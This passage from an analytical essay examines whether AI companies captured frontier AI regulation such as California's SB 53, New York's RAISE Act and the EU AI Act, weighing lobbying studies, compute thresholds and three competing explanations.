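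The columns differ widely, which shows that the results depend heavily on where the articles came from. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, but had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", so the 249 instances are not a count of captured rules. The total would include a company's failed lobbying or a copyright dispute unrelated to frontier safety. The researchers nevertheless urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their data can support.

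The study is more useful as a record of what companies and their allies argue in public. The leading arguments are for less regulation, which fits corrosive capture better than Sacks's theory. However, the study's list of mechanisms has no category for companies that support strict rules to hurt their rivals, so the researchers would probably have missed some such cases.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined a narrower channel, public comments, in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials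 with technical material. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important stage might come before there is a draft for the public to comment on.

### Who bears the costs

The main duties in the US state laws fall on the largest developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, at around $100 million. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties through a revenue threshold, which legislators raised fivefold while amending the bill. Established companies that wanted to burden newcomers would have had no reason to want that increase.

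Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei defended Anthropic by saying it tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The exemptions in SB 53 support him, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold. WIRED suggested that a few promising start-ups might still reach the threshold, since a competitive model now takes billions of dollars in capital. But money raised from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up could raise billions and avoid those duties until it had large sales.

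Europe's rules could become more of a barrier. At the same cost per operation, a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $10 million to train. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, and prefers to regulate large companies as a whole. This approach would protect newcomers but could miss a dangerous model from a small developer. Bommasani and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek as an influential developer that a size test might miss.

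The cost of compliance is less clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that it will be a small fraction of the cost of development. If this is right, even companies just above the thresholds should be able to afford it.

### Three explanations tested against the rules

| Evidence | Large firms wanted to keep rivals out | Firms wanted weak rules instead of strong ones | Firms were divided and safety groups won part of what they sought |
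|---|---|---|---|
| State laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Against | Neutral | For |
| Most developers opposed SB 1047 | Against | For | Neutral |
| California and New York dropped stricter provisions | Against | For | For |
| Anthropic backed state laws that other companies resisted | Some support | Against | For |
| Illinois added independent audits | Neutral | Against | For |
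| Companies sought federal preemption of state laws | Against | For | Neutral |

The theory that large firms wanted to keep rivals out fits the evidence worst. Google, Meta and OpenAI would hardly have fought SB 1047 if they had expected it to protect them from competition. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also described companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, which would have exempted more models.

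A narrower claim of regulatory capture is more plausible. Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires, so complying probably cost it less than it cost Meta or xAI. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to support the bill. But the public also gains when less careful companies have to disclose more, and having a commercial motive doesn't prove capture. Anthropic has since asked states to go further. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

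Future rules could still protect the leading companies. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic help decide who may audit the industry, and restrictions on distillation would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

There is much better evidence that firms wanted weak rules. The best example is California's decision to drop independent audits from SB 53. The governor's own experts had recommended outside verification, and their recommendation is a reasonable, though contestable, standard of the public interest. Legislators dropped the audits in response to opposition, some of it from developers' trade groups.

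The cause is harder to prove, because it isn't clear who asked for the audits to be cut, and legislators also had to avoid another veto. They may have doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, although the audits wouldn't have started until 2030. This looks like corrosive capture of a weak kind, since the public is still better off with SB 53 than with no law, but the public record doesn't prove that capture occurred.

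Disagreement among developers explains more of the history, including why any laws passed, than joint control by the companies does. Safety groups sponsored bills, and legislators found a version that at least one leading company would support. Illinois then required the audits that California had dropped, which would be odd if the companies had jointly controlled the outcome.

This explanation is also the easiest to fit to the facts, because almost any compromise can look like a partial victory. A harder test is whether safety groups ever won a law that every leading developer opposed, and no US state has enacted one. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The companies didn't control the state legislatures, but their combined opposition may have been enough to stop a bill.

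Europe went further and included general-purpose models in the AI Act, despite lobbying by large technology companies to keep them out. The companies did influence the details of the code of practice.

Carpenter and Moss note that other interests can capture regulation too, including activists who value safety more than the public does, so the safety community's influence deserves the same scrutiny as the companies'. There is little sign that the community pushed regulation beyond what the public wanted. In one UK survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But they may want it for reasons such as privacy or jobs, so the survey doesn't prove that they share the safety community's priorities.

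### What co-production adds, and what it can excuse

The test for capture needs a standard of the public interest that doesn't come from the industry. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed could provide one. That works for an established agency, which critics can accuse of departing from its statute. The approach is less useful for frontier AI, because companies and safety researchers helped define the problem before legislatures acted.

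Co-production helps explain how that happened. Once governments had settled on a computing threshold and a short list of catastrophes, a law could fully serve its stated purpose and still ignore most other harms. A researcher who compared the law with its purpose would find no capture, because the more important influence would have come earlier, when a few companies and policy researchers helped decide what the purpose should be.

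Birhane and colleagues count officials' adoption of the industry's arguments as a mechanism of capture. But officials also have their own reasons to promote AI, such as economic growth and competition with China, so companies may not have needed to persuade them.

Saying that everyone shaped the rules can become an excuse. A company that lobbied against audits could accurately call the final law a joint product, and so could a legislator who gave in. But that description leaves out that some participants could block a provision while others had no chance to comment on it. An industry can also adapt to its regulator in small ways and still get what it wants on the provisions that would cost it the most.

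So researchers still need to know who asked for each change. Legislatures could make this much easier to find out by publishing the requests behind major amendments, including any that companies make in private.
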